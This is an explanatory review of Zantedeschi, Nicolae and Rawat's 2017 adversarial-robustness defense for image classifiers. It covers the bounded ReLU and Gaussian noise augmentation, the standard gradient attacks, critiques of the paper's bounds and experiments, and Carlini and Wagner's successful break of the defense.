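# "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017)

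## The problem the paper addressed and what it claimed

Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*, proposed two changes to image classifiers that add little computation and make them harder to fool with adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them. One change caps the output of every unit in the network (the "bounded ReLU"). The other trains the network on extra copies of its images with random Gaussian noise added ("Gaussian data augmentation"). The paper appeared at a security workshop on 3 November 2017. Later that month, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, reported defeating the defense with "only a slight increase in distortion".

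### How a small change can flip a label

A classifier receives a grayscale picture as a list of numbers, one per pixel, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). Pictures in MNIST, the collection of handwritten digits used in much of this research, are 28 × 28 pixels, so each is a list of 784 numbers. The network turns this list into ten scores, called logits, one for each digit. A final function, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label.

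A network is trained to reduce its loss, J(θ, x, y), which measures its error given parameters θ, an image x and the image's correct label y. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, meaning how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to x, which shows whether brightening each of the 784 pixels would raise or lower the loss. Changing the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss makes the network more likely to mislabel the image.

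Szegedy and colleagues noticed in 2013 that such nudges could be too small to see. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple account of why such small changes work. Consider a single unit that multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If every pixel shifts by ε, upward where its weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn, where n is the number of pixels and m is the average size of a weight. The effect therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. On an MNIST image with ε = 0.1, the sum rises by 78.4 times the average size of a weight. If the direction of each shift were random, most of the contributions would cancel and the typical change would be nearer 2.8 times a typical weight, which is why random noise makes a poor attack.

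Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that popular designs behave linearly enough for the reasoning to apply. They altered a photograph's pixel values by ε = 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store, and this changed the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave it.

### What counts as small, and what the attacker knows

The usual measure below is L2 distortion, the Euclidean distance between the original image and the altered one, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distortion of 1.0. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives 2.8, about the same as flipping eight pixels completely, though the two results look nothing alike. Other attacks limit the largest change to any single pixel (the L∞ distance), which would be 0.1 for the shifted image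 and 1.0 for the one with flipped pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that no such distance matches human perception perfectly. A small distance therefore doesn't guarantee that the eye can't detect the change.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the defended model's structure and parameters, and can therefore compute its gradients directly. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge but can often still succeed, because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one network frequently fools another. In the slides of a talk, *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017) define the black-box attacker as someone with access to the model's inputs and outputs. Their black-box tests are narrower, because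 the attacker never uses the defended model's outputs. They built the altered images on one network and tried them on another.

### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues takes the linear argument literally. It computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

The method clips pixel values to the range from 0 to 1. As Carlini and Wagner stress, it is designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest alteration that works.

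*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) added a small random step before the gradient step. In the formula given by *Torchattacks* (2020), the documentation for a software library, the random step has size α and the gradient step shrinks to ε − α, so the total stays within the same budget. Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 and also deducted it from the budget. The random step helps because some defended models have a loss that curves sharply around each image, which leaves the gradient there pointing in a useless direction, a problem called gradient masking. A random step can move the image out of that region, which is how *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, explains the attack's higher success rate on such models.

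The Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which Papernot and colleagues introduced in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), tries to change only a few pixels. It computes how each pixel affects each class score, picks the pixels that most raise the desired class's score while lowering the others, changes those pixels, and repeats.

DeepFool, by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, searches for the smallest change to an image that moves it across a class boundary. It treats the boundaries near the current image as flat, moves the image to the closest one, and repeats this until the label changes.

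The Carlini–Wagner attack searches hardest. For an alteration δ and a wrong label t of the attacker's choosing, it solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

where g is zero or less exactly when the network assigns the label t. In the form Carlini and Wagner favored, g is the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of t, or zero if that difference is negative. The first term keeps the alteration small and the second makes it succeed. The constant c sets the balance between them, and the attack tries several values of c to find the smallest alteration that still works. A change of variables described in *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, keeps the pixels in range, so that an ordinary optimizer can take many small steps without hitting a wall.

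Carlini and Wagner used logits to get around defensive distillation, a defense that trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. Distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) explains that it did so by denying the attacker a usable loss gradient. Bypassing the softmax restored the gradient, and Carlini and Wagner then succeeded on 100% of images. They advised designers to try their attacks on any new defense "before placing any faith in" it. By November 2017, Zantedeschi and colleagues listed the attack in their slides as the "strongest to date".

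### Adversarial training and its price

The best-known defense in 2017 was adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples and trains the network on them with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues' version gives equal weight to the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM counterpart, and recomputes the counterpart as the network changes. On MNIST this cut one network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. FGSM needs only one extra gradient per image, while earlier attempts relied on an optimization for every image that was too slow for extensive experiments.

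Training on single-step attacks takes less computation, but Tramèr and colleagues showed that it has a degenerate solution, in which the network's loss becomes distorted near the data so that single-step attacks are weak while stronger ones still work. They examined an Inception v3 network trained this way on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Single-step examples computed on the network itself produced an error rate of 26.6%, while examples with perturbations of the same size computed on a different, undefended network produced 36.3%. An attacker with full knowledge of the model did worse than one without it, which is hard to explain unless the model's gradients are misleading.

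In 2017, Madry and colleagues proposed training against a multi-step attack, which comes much closer to the worst case. But an attack with k gradient steps adds k gradient computations to every training update, so training takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation as usual. At that point, attempts to achieve white-box robustness through adversarial training on a dataset the size of ImageNet had failed. The extra computation was still motivating research three years later, when *Towards Rapid and Robust Adversarial Training with One-Step Attacks* (2020) reviewed several efforts to make the single-step version safe and added another. In mid-2017, adversarial training could be fast or effective against strong attacks, but not both, so a defense that required almost no extra computation had obvious appeal.

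The IBM team's slides summarize the computation needed for adversarial training as "train + attack + retrain", meaning two full training runs with an attack in between. This describes a procedure that attacks a finished model and then trains again, but not the recipe of Goodfellow and colleagues, which makes its examples during a single run. The extra computation depended mainly on the number of attack steps.

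Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat compared their method with three other defenses in experiments. Feature squeezing rounds pixel values to fewer shades (on MNIST, black and white). Label smoothing trains the network to give the correct class a probability of 0.9 instead of 1. Virtual adversarial training adds the perturbation that most changes the network's own output, so constructing the perturbation requires no labels.

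### Authors, versions and claims

Zantedeschi was a research intern in Mathieu Sinn's team at IBM Research in Dublin for part of 2017, according to ServiceNow AI Research's staff profile, *Valentina Zantedeschi*. The slides from that November also list Jean Monnet University in Saint-Étienne. Nicolae was a research scientist at the Dublin laboratory and had a doctorate from Saint-Étienne, according to DefCamp's conference biography, *Irina Nicolae*. Rawat belonged to the same IBM group.

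They posted the first version of the paper online on 21 July 2017. They had experimented only on MNIST, and they cited the Carlini–Wagner attack but did not run it. In the second version, posted on 30 August, they added the attack, CIFAR-10 (60,000 small color photographs in ten categories), and a measure called local loss sensitivity, which is the average length of the loss gradient with respect to the input. The paper appeared on pages 39–49 of the proceedings of AISec, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, in Dallas. Nicolae (2017) presented the results at the DefCamp security conference on 10 November, in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Examples for Deep Neural Networks*, and the slides for a second security conference, GreHack, followed a week later.

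The authors did not say that they had made classifiers secure. Their abstract speaks of a model "less likely to be fooled", and both talks ended on the message that the problem of adversarial examples still "needs to be solved" before people apply machine learning. What they did claim, across the paper and the talks, comes to five things:

1. **The defense adds almost no training cost.** It requires one training run, and drawing Gaussian noise takes far less computation than crafting adversarial examples. Prediction costs nothing extra.
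2. **Accuracy on clean images does not suffer.** The July version adds that the noise sometimes improves it.
3. **The defense does not depend on the attack.** The slides call it "agnostic to attack strategy". In one sense this is true by construction, since neither change uses adversarial examples. Whether the protection holds up whatever the attacker does is a separate matter, and only experiments with strong attacks can settle it.
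4. **It beats the rival defenses, in white-box and black-box settings alike.** The July version limits its black-box claim to "most cases". The slides drop the qualification.
5. **Attacks become visible.** An attacker has to alter the image so much that a person would notice. Here too the wording hardened: the July version has the defense "potentially" making adversarial examples detectable by eye, while the November slides state flatly that the necessary perturbation "becomes visually detectable". The claim concerns the smallest alteration that works, so its strength depends on how well the attack behind the measurement searches for small alterations.

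## How the two changes work, and whether the arguments for them hold

The cap acts inside the network and the noise acts on the training images, so each needs its own argument. Zantedeschi and colleagues derived a bound on how much the network's output can change with the cap in place. They also argued that the noise smooths the network's decisions, and ran a small experiment to show it.

### The cap and its bound

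Each unit in a network passes its weighted sum through an activation function. The usual choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative sums with 0 and leaves positive ones alone. The bounded ReLU (BReLU), which the IBM team took from earlier work on making training more stable, adds a ceiling t:

f_t(x) = 0 if x < 0; x if 0 ≤ x < t; t if x ≥ t

If t is too small, little of the signal gets through and the network classifies poorly. If t is too large, no unit reaches the ceiling and the network behaves like an ordinary ReLU network. The team advised choosing t based on the range of the inputs, and used t = 1 for pixels that ranged from 0 to 1.

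The argument for a ceiling assumes that adversarial examples work by building up error across layers, which ReLU does not limit. A small change to the input slightly shifts every unit in the first layer. Each unit in the second layer adds up many of those shifts, and the error can grow from layer to layer until the network predicts the wrong class.

To make the point formal, Zantedeschi and colleagues used Lipschitz constants. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a ReLU network F with L layers, multiplying the layers' constants gives

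‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ M‖Δx‖, with M = M₁ × M₂ × … × M_L

For a BReLU network they gave instead

‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ t‖**1**‖

where **1** is a list of ones, one for each output unit, so that ‖**1**‖ is the square root of the number of units. They called this bound tighter for small enough t, and stressed that it does not depend on the learned parameters.

The second inequality is true for any layer of BReLU units, since an output between 0 and t can't change by more than t. But several short derivations from the definitions show that it is nearly useless as evidence of robustness.

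The right-hand side no longer contains Δx, the size of the alteration, so the bound is the same for an invisible change as for swapping the image for a different one. For a layer of 128 units at t = 1, it is √128, or about 11.3. If F means the whole classifier, its outputs are softmax probabilities, and two lists of probabilities cannot differ by more than √2, or about 1.4, so every ReLU network already satisfies a much stronger bound.

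If F means the last hidden layer, the class scores still depend on the weights that come after it. For example, if the weights for two classes differ by 0.5 on each of the 128 units, the gap between the two scores can move by as much as 64. The limit on how far the scores can move therefore depends on learned parameters, contrary to the paper's claim. A bound of this kind also can't guarantee that a particular image keeps its label, because it covers a change from any image to any other. If one image's lead over the runner-up class were larger than the maximum possible movement, the network would give every image the same label.

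Below the ceiling, BReLU has a slope of 1, like ReLU, so a small alteration spreads through both networks in the same way as long as no unit is near t. Any plain ReLU network can also be converted into a BReLU network that behaves identically. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so each layer's outputs have a maximum. Dividing each layer's outputs by that maximum and multiplying the next layer's weights by it keeps every unit at or below 1 without changing the scores for any image. The new network therefore has the same adversarial examples. Since the cap doesn't rule out any fragile ReLU classifier, any benefit has to come from the weights that training finds with the cap in place.

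When the input to a bounded ReLU is well above the ceiling, small changes to it don't affect the output, as the team intended. But the unit also passes no gradient back, so the cap can cause gradient masking, which hinders gradient-based attacks without making the network more robust. Experiments with a weak attack can't distinguish between these two effects.

The older bound, M‖Δx‖, is more useful, and it also holds for BReLU networks because BReLU never stretches distances. However, calculating M by multiplying the layers' constants typically gives a very pessimistic figure, as the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* explains (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026). If the class scores have a known, small constant L, the bound guarantees that no alteration shorter than the winning score's lead divided by L√2 can change the label. For example, a lead of 1 with L = 1 protects an image against L2 distortions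 up to about 0.71.

A ceiling can contribute to such a guarantee. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, let the network learn a separate ceiling for each unit and computed a bound around each image. If a unit provably stays at 0, or at its ceiling, for every alteration within a chosen radius, it passes on no change, so they could delete its row and column from the weight matrices. This shrinks the product of constants. Training made more than 45% of rows and columns removable, and the capped ReLU version certified 54.3% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 36/255, about 0.14. The ceiling helped because the bound accounted for which units had saturated near each image, which the IBM bound does not do.

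Erichson, Yao and Mahoney (2019), in *JumpReLU*, proposed an activation function that cuts small signals instead of large ones. It sets any signal below a threshold to zero, and an engineer can add it to a network after training.

### Training on noisy copies

Gaussian data augmentation (GDA) makes the network minimize its average loss over random noise as well as over the training images:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E_Δx J(θ, x + Δx, y), with Δx drawn from N(0, σ²) for each pixel

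A computer can't average over all possible noise, so Zantedeschi and colleagues averaged over N noisy copies of each image. They used N = 10, with σ = 0.3 on MNIST and σ = 0.05 on CIFAR-10. Drawing the noise takes little computation, but with ten copies added to each original, one pass over the data takes eleven times as many gradient computations. Total training computation rises by the same factor unless the number of passes falls.

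Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat gave two reasons for expecting training with noise to help. They argued that adversarial training strengthens the network in only one direction per image, while noise covers many, and that Gaussian noise in particular encourages the network to lower its confidence gradually as inputs get farther from a training image.

As an illustration, Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat trained a small network with two hidden layers on two sets of points in the plane, one forming concentric circles and the other interlocking half-moons. For each original point they added one artificial point, made by one of five methods: FGSM, virtual adversarial training, JSMA, uniform noise or Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3. In the plots, confidence changes most smoothly under Gaussian noise, with no loss of accuracy on the original points.

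The argument about confidence is half right. Take two training images, x₁ and x₂, from different classes. The classifier that minimizes the noisy loss exactly has log-odds in favor of the first class, at a point z, of

(‖z − x₂‖² − ‖z − x₁‖²) / 2σ²

Between the two images this changes steadily, as the team hoped. Beyond x₁, away from x₂, it keeps growing, so the ideal classifier becomes more confident farther from the data. The noise does not prevent a network from being confident in regions without training data, and such confidence was one of the faults the team found with adversarial training.

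Testing random directions in the plane also makes them look more effective than they would in higher dimensions. A random direction in the plane has a one in four chance of falling within 45 degrees of any given direction. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the chance is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰.

### What the noise penalizes

A Taylor expansion shows what GDA does when the noise is small. Near an image x,

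J(x + Δx) ≈ J(x) + ∇J · Δx + ½ Δxᵀ H Δx

where H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes how the loss bends. Now average over the noise. It is as likely to brighten a pixel as to darken it, so the middle term averages to zero. The pixels' noise values are independent with variance σ², which leaves only the diagonal of H in the last term:

E[J(x + Δx)] ≈ J(x) + (σ²/2) · tr(H)

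The trace, tr(H), is the sum of the loss's curvatures along all the pixel axes. GDA therefore adds a penalty on total curvature, with a weight of 0.045 on MNIST and 0.00125 on CIFAR-10. This supports the claim that noise makes the loss smoother.

The penalty is weakest on images that the network already classifies with high confidence. In a ReLU network with two classes, the scores are linear within small regions, where the trace equals p(1 − p)‖g‖². Here p is the probability of the correct class, and g is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. When g is large, a small change to the image can make the two scores equal. But the factor p(1 − p) falls from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.01 when p is 0.99, so at high confidence the penalty does very little to shrink g.

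The expansion is reasonably accurate for σ = 0.05 but less accurate for σ = 0.3, where the noise moves an image well outside its immediate neighborhood. Clipping also removes the negative half of the noise on a black pixel, so the average shift at σ = 0.3 is about +0.12 and the first-order term no longer cancels.

### The missing premise in the sampling bound

The method uses ten copies to approximate the average loss over all possible noise. Citing Hoeffding's inequality, Zantedeschi and colleagues stated that the average loss over N copies differs from this average by r or more with probability at most exp(−r²N / 2σ²).

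Hoeffding's inequality applies to quantities that stay within a known range, but the loss has no upper limit, because it grows indefinitely as the probability of the correct label approaches zero. In addition, σ describes the spread of the pixel noise, whereas the inequality requires the spread of the loss. The paper doesn't supply the premise needed to connect the two.

A Lipschitz condition would do it. If moving an image by a distance d never changes the loss by more than ℓd, a standard result on Gaussian noise gives a probability of at most

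2 · exp(−r²N / 2ℓ²σ²)

With ℓ = 1, this is the paper's formula apart from the factor of 2. The bound depends heavily on ℓ. For N = 10, σ = 0.3 and an error of r = 0.3, it is 1.3% when ℓ = 1 but 190% when ℓ = 10, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 100%. The argument can't simply assume that ℓ is small, because the defense is meant to keep the loss from changing quickly in the first place.

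The repair is easy, but even a perfect estimate of the average loss under noise would not determine the loss in the single worst direction.

### Why random directions can miss the worst one

The noise is large. The squared noise on each pixel value averages σ², so the noise over n values has a length close to σ√n. Before clipping, that is 8.4 on MNIST (0.3 × √784) and 2.8 on CIFAR-10 (0.05 × √3072). However, a network that copes with random changes of length 8.4 may still fail on a deliberate change of length 1.

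But nearly all of that length is in directions that don't matter. Along any fixed direction, such as the shortest path to the class boundary, the noise has a typical size of only σ, or 0.3 on MNIST, and the rest is spread over the 783 perpendicular directions. An attacker puts the whole alteration into the direction that matters. If the loss curves only along that direction, an alteration of length 8.4 along it raises the second-order term by 784 times as much as noise of the same length does on average.

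Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, give an exact relation for a linear classifier. If it mislabels a fraction μ of the noisy copies of an image, the nearest error lies at a distance of

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.3 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.70, a twelfth of the length of the noise. Ford and colleagues found that several real image classifiers, including some trained on noise, stay fairly close to this linear prediction.

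The relation favors GDA up to a point, because fewer errors in noise mean a more distant boundary, but the returns diminish fast. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% moves the boundary from 0.70 to 0.93. Moving it to 3.0 would require an error rate below one in 10²³, and no feasible number of noisy copies would be enough to train a model to that rate or to confirm it.

Ten noisy copies per image explore very little of the space around it. If 1% of the noise around an image leads to an error, there is about a 90% chance that all ten copies miss it. On average, ten random directions also capture only 10/784, or 1.3%, of the squared length of any particular direction on MNIST, and 0.3% on CIFAR-10. These figures overstate the problem somewhat, because the network shares its parameters across 60,000 training images and what it learns around one digit helps with others. Still, "exploring multiple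 directions" is a weaker argument in high dimensions than it sounds. How far noise training moves the boundary has to be measured, and Carlini and Wagner's attack provided one such measurement.

Adversarial training differs from GDA in just this respect. It replaces the average over noise with a maximum:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ max over ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + Δx, y)

Zantedeschi and colleagues presented the average as an advantage because it takes in all local alterations, not only the most threatening one. But an attacker needs just one alteration, so the most threatening one is what matters. Noise averages away the first-order term of the expansion, while an FGSM step of size ε raises it by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components. Training on FGSM examples therefore directly penalizes large gradients. Brau and colleagues point out that adversarial training gives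 no guarantee either, because the attack used in training only approximates the maximum.

### Noise at prediction, and a guarantee

Noise does lead to a guarantee if the classifier also uses it when making predictions. In randomized smoothing, the method that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, put on a firm footing, a base network labels many noisy copies of the input and the most common label wins. If the winning class has probability p_A under the noise and the runner-up has p_B, no alteration with an L2 length below

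R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can change the vote. With σ = 0.3, p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, R is 0.70.

That is the same number as in the linear example above, and the proof explains why. Suppose the base network gives class A to 99% of the noisy copies, and an alteration δ shifts all the copies. Of all the networks consistent with that 99%, the one that loses the most votes to the shift has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Even that network keeps a majority for class A until the length of δ reaches σΦ⁻¹(0.99), which is 0.70 here. This is the exact distance to the nearest error for a linear classifier, but only a lower bound on that distance for the smoothed vote.

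The guarantee applies to the vote, not to a network trained with GDA and used in the ordinary way, on one clean image at a time. Such a network can still make errors in a region so thin that random noise almost never lands there, but an attacker can deliberately target it. Voting makes these regions harmless because they affect too few votes to change the result.

This method still uses GDA. Cohen and colleagues trained their base network on noisy images, because a network trained only on clean images often mislabels the noisy copies it must classify. They also cite the IBM paper among earlier papers suggesting that Gaussian augmentation could supplement or replace adversarial training.

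Voting loses one advantage of the IBM defense, which adds no computation at prediction time. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 100,000 noisy copies and 110 seconds, though a prediction without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. The certificate can also be wrong, with a probability of up to 0.1% in the tests. In return, voting certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly labeled at a radius of 0.5, and 37% at a radius of 1.0. A distortion of 1.0 could change a thousand of a photograph's pixel values by 8 each, on a scale of 0 to 255.

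These figures have since risen a good deal. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a system that uses an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it. On a sample of only 100 ImageNet images, it certified 74% at radius 0.5 and 64% at radius 1.0. On MNIST at radius 1.25, the same approach reached 92.0%, against 50.6% for the 2019 method. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) describes a method that certifies nearly ten times faster by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation.

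The other route controls the constant M directly, by building every layer so that it can't stretch distances. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such a network to two billion parameters. Its certificates hold with certainty and need only one pass through the network, but they cover fewer images (22.4% of ImageNet at radius 1.0 and 41.2% at radius 36/255).

Both routes remain hard to extend to the designs behind current AI systems. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no one who had used the Lipschitz constant of a transformer (the architecture of modern language models) to certify it at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. Smoothing avoids that obstacle for image classification because it treats the network as a black box. For models that take in images and produce text, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports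 certificates for the image encoder, but certifying the whole system through to its written answer is still an open problem.

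## What the experiments showed, and what a stronger attack found

Zantedeschi and colleagues tested their defense on two small networks. One was a plain convolutional network (CNN) with three convolutional layers and a softmax. The other, a "ResNet", was about the same size but had a shortcut that carried an early layer's output past the layers after it. They trained on the standard 60,000 MNIST and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images and tested on another 10,000 from each dataset.

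Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat used five attacks: FGSM, FGSM with a random first step, JSMA, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack. They compared their defense with feature squeezing, label smoothing, virtual adversarial training, and adversarial training on FGSM examples (ε = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10).

### Three measures besides accuracy

The team argued that accuracy alone can be misleading, because an attack that must badly distort an image to change its label has arguably failed, so they added three other measures.

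Empirical robustness is the average of ‖Δx‖₂ / ‖x‖₂, where Δx is the alteration that a given attack needed to change the label. A score of 0.2 means the alteration was, on average, a fifth as long as the image. The smallest alteration that would work may be smaller than the one an attack finds, so an inefficient attack makes a network look more robust than it is.

The distance to the training set is the average Euclidean distance from each adversarial example to the nearest training image. It tends to grow with the size of the alteration, so it has the same weakness.

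Local loss sensitivity is the average length of the loss gradient over the M test images:

ℓ = (1/M) Σ ‖∇ₓ J(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)‖₂

The team offered this as an estimate of the network's Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope anywhere, while this measure is the average slope at the test images. The average also depends heavily on the network's confidence. In a two-class network, the gradient's length is (1 − p)‖g‖, where p is the probability of the correct class and g is the gradient of the difference between the two scores. Multiplying both scores by 10 changes no labels, so every adversarial example still works. But it cuts the gradient's length from about 0.05‖g‖ to less than 10⁻¹²‖g‖ for an image whose correct class leads by 3. A low sensitivity is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

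### The gains

For the main white-box comparison on MNIST, the team increased the FGSM alteration in small increments until the label changed.

| Defense (CNN, MNIST) | Accuracy under attack | Empirical robustness | Distance to training set | Local loss sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.07% | 0.202 | 3.90 | 0.0609 |
| Feature squeezing | 35.61% | 0.143 | 3.01 | 0.1215 |
| Label smoothing | 37.06% | 0.152 | 3.18 | 0.2289 |
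| FGSM adversarial training | 56.44% | 0.226 | 4.33 | 0.0748 |
| Virtual adversarial training | 73.32% | 0.308 | 6.64 | 0.0741 |
| GDA | 73.96% | 0.440 | 10.36 | 0.0244 |
| GDA + BReLU | 69.56% | 0.471 | 9.31 | 0.0753 |

With both changes, empirical robustness rose from 0.202 to 0.471, a factor of 2.3, and was far higher than with any rival defense. The accuracy column is harder to interpret, since the attack was supposed to continue until the label changed. Presumably it never succeeded on the images that were still classified correctly, which would mean that it failed on about half the images even with no defense.

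The cap alone also helped the CNN. Under white-box FGSM with ε = 0.1, replacing ReLU with BReLU raised its MNIST accuracy from 73.88% to 87.74%. On CIFAR-10, the team made FGSM examples on the undefended ResNet and tested them on the CNN. Noise training raised the CNN's accuracy from 51.55% to 59.96%. The gain was larger when the attack started with a random step, from 57.22% to 71.93%.

### Results that count against the claims

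The team used the comparison of architectures to test their theory that errors build up across layers. The alternative was that adversarial examples work by switching off units the network needs, in which case the ResNet's shortcut should help and the cap should hurt. The ResNet did no better than the CNN, and the cap helped the CNN, so they concluded that accumulated error was the main cause.

But the cap lowered the ResNet's white-box accuracy from 61.88% to 58.51%. If unbounded units let errors build up, a cap should have helped the ResNet too. The team ran the remaining defense experiments only on the CNN, so the evidence for the cap comes from one architecture.

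The sensitivity results also conflict with the paper's conclusion that the combined method gives a smoother model. Noise alone cut sensitivity by 60%, but adding the cap raised it to 0.0753, above the undefended network's 0.0609. The measure is poor, as explained above, but the team used it as their evidence for smoothness.

On CIFAR-10, three of the five transferred attacks left both versions of the defense slightly worse off than no defense at all:

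| Transferred attack (accuracy of the CNN, CIFAR-10) | No defense | GDA | GDA + BReLU | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 51.55% | 59.96% | 55.65% | 49.90% |
| Random step + FGSM | 57.22% | 71.93% | 69.43% | 56.68% |
| DeepFool | 77.76% | 76.80% | 74.97% | 75.80% |
| JSMA | 76.85% | 76.45% | 74.73% | 74.78% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 77.79% | 76.61% | 74.78% | 75.66% |

Zantedeschi and colleagues wrote that their methods were consistently more robust than the other defenses on this dataset. This is true of noise used alone, but the combined method was slightly less robust than label smoothing under the same three attacks, by less than a point each time.

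These small deficits most likely arose because the attacks hardly transferred. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner examples barely cross one network's decision boundary, and such images often stay on the correct side of another's. The undefended network's accuracy was nearly the same under all three attacks, so these rows may mostly reflect accuracy on clean images, which isn't in any of the paper's tables. If so, noise training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about one point, and the combination lowered it by about three. Those losses would be small, but the paper claimed that there were none.

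On MNIST, feature squeezing had the highest accuracy under the random-step attack, at 91.09%, compared with 80.25% for noise training and 40.70% for no defense. It rounds each pixel to black or white, which erases any change that doesn't cross the midpoint and suits images that are already nearly black and white. Yet it had the lowest empirical robustness of all in the white-box test, so a defense that does very well against transferred examples can still fail badly when the attacker can compute its gradients.

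### The test that was missing

All the white-box results in the paper use FGSM or its random-step variant. The results for JSMA, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack use only adversarial examples crafted on an undefended ResNet and transferred to the defended network. The paper therefore has no result for a strong attack aimed directly at the defended network, although the team had the code for one.

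The transfers could not fill that gap, because most of the examples were harmless even to an undefended model. On MNIST, the undefended CNN still labeled 93.10% of the transferred Carlini–Wagner examples correctly, which left little room to measure any defense's benefit. Noise training raised this to 97.87%, and the cap to 98.03%.

The adversarial training baseline was also weak. It used single-step examples, and if the team followed the "train + attack + retrain" procedure in their slides, the retrained network never trained against attacks on itself. That could explain why adversarial training raised empirical robustness only from 0.202 to 0.226. The experiments did not include the multi-step training that Madry and colleagues proposed the same year, so they don't show that the paper's defense beats adversarial training in general.

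At the same workshop, Carlini and Wagner (2017) reported in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* that they had broken ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. They recommended testing defenses with strong iterative attacks instead of FGSM or JSMA alone, and with white-box attacks by someone who knows about the defense. They also recommended testing on more than MNIST, which the IBM paper did, and releasing code. In their slides for the talk, they listed "Efficient Defenses" among fifteen recent papers and asked which of the defenses were robust.

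### Carlini and Wagner's test

Carlini and Wagner responded to this defense on 22 November 2017, nineteen days after the workshop. They could not obtain the IBM team's code, so they rebuilt the defense from the paper's description, with a cap of 1 and the same noise levels. They report training on noisy images with fresh noise for each, whereas the IBM team had trained on each original plus ten noisy copies. This difference may have shifted the results somewhat.

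They then ran their unmodified L2 attack on the defended network. They used the first 1,000 test images, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target for each, and the attack succeeded every time.

| Network | Mean L2 distortion, MNIST | Change | Mean L2 distortion, CIFAR-10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 2.04 | – | 0.56 | – |
| BReLU only | 2.14 | +5% | 0.58 | +4% |
| Gaussian noise only | 2.66 | +30% | 0.66 | +18% |
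| Both | 2.58 | +26% | 0.67 | +20% |

The 100% success rate is less informative than it sounds, because an attacker with no limit on distortion can turn a 3 into a genuine 8. It does show that the defense didn't stop the attack from using gradients to succeed. The distortion figures measure how much protection the network gained, which was small but not zero.

The distortion was too small to support the claim that attacks become visible. On MNIST, a distortion of 2.04 equals flipping about four pixels from black to white, and 2.58 equals flipping between six and seven. On CIFAR-10, a distortion of 0.67 spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values would change each by about 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, about the same as for the undefended network. Carlini and Wagner judged the adversarial examples "not more visually detectable than an undefended network".

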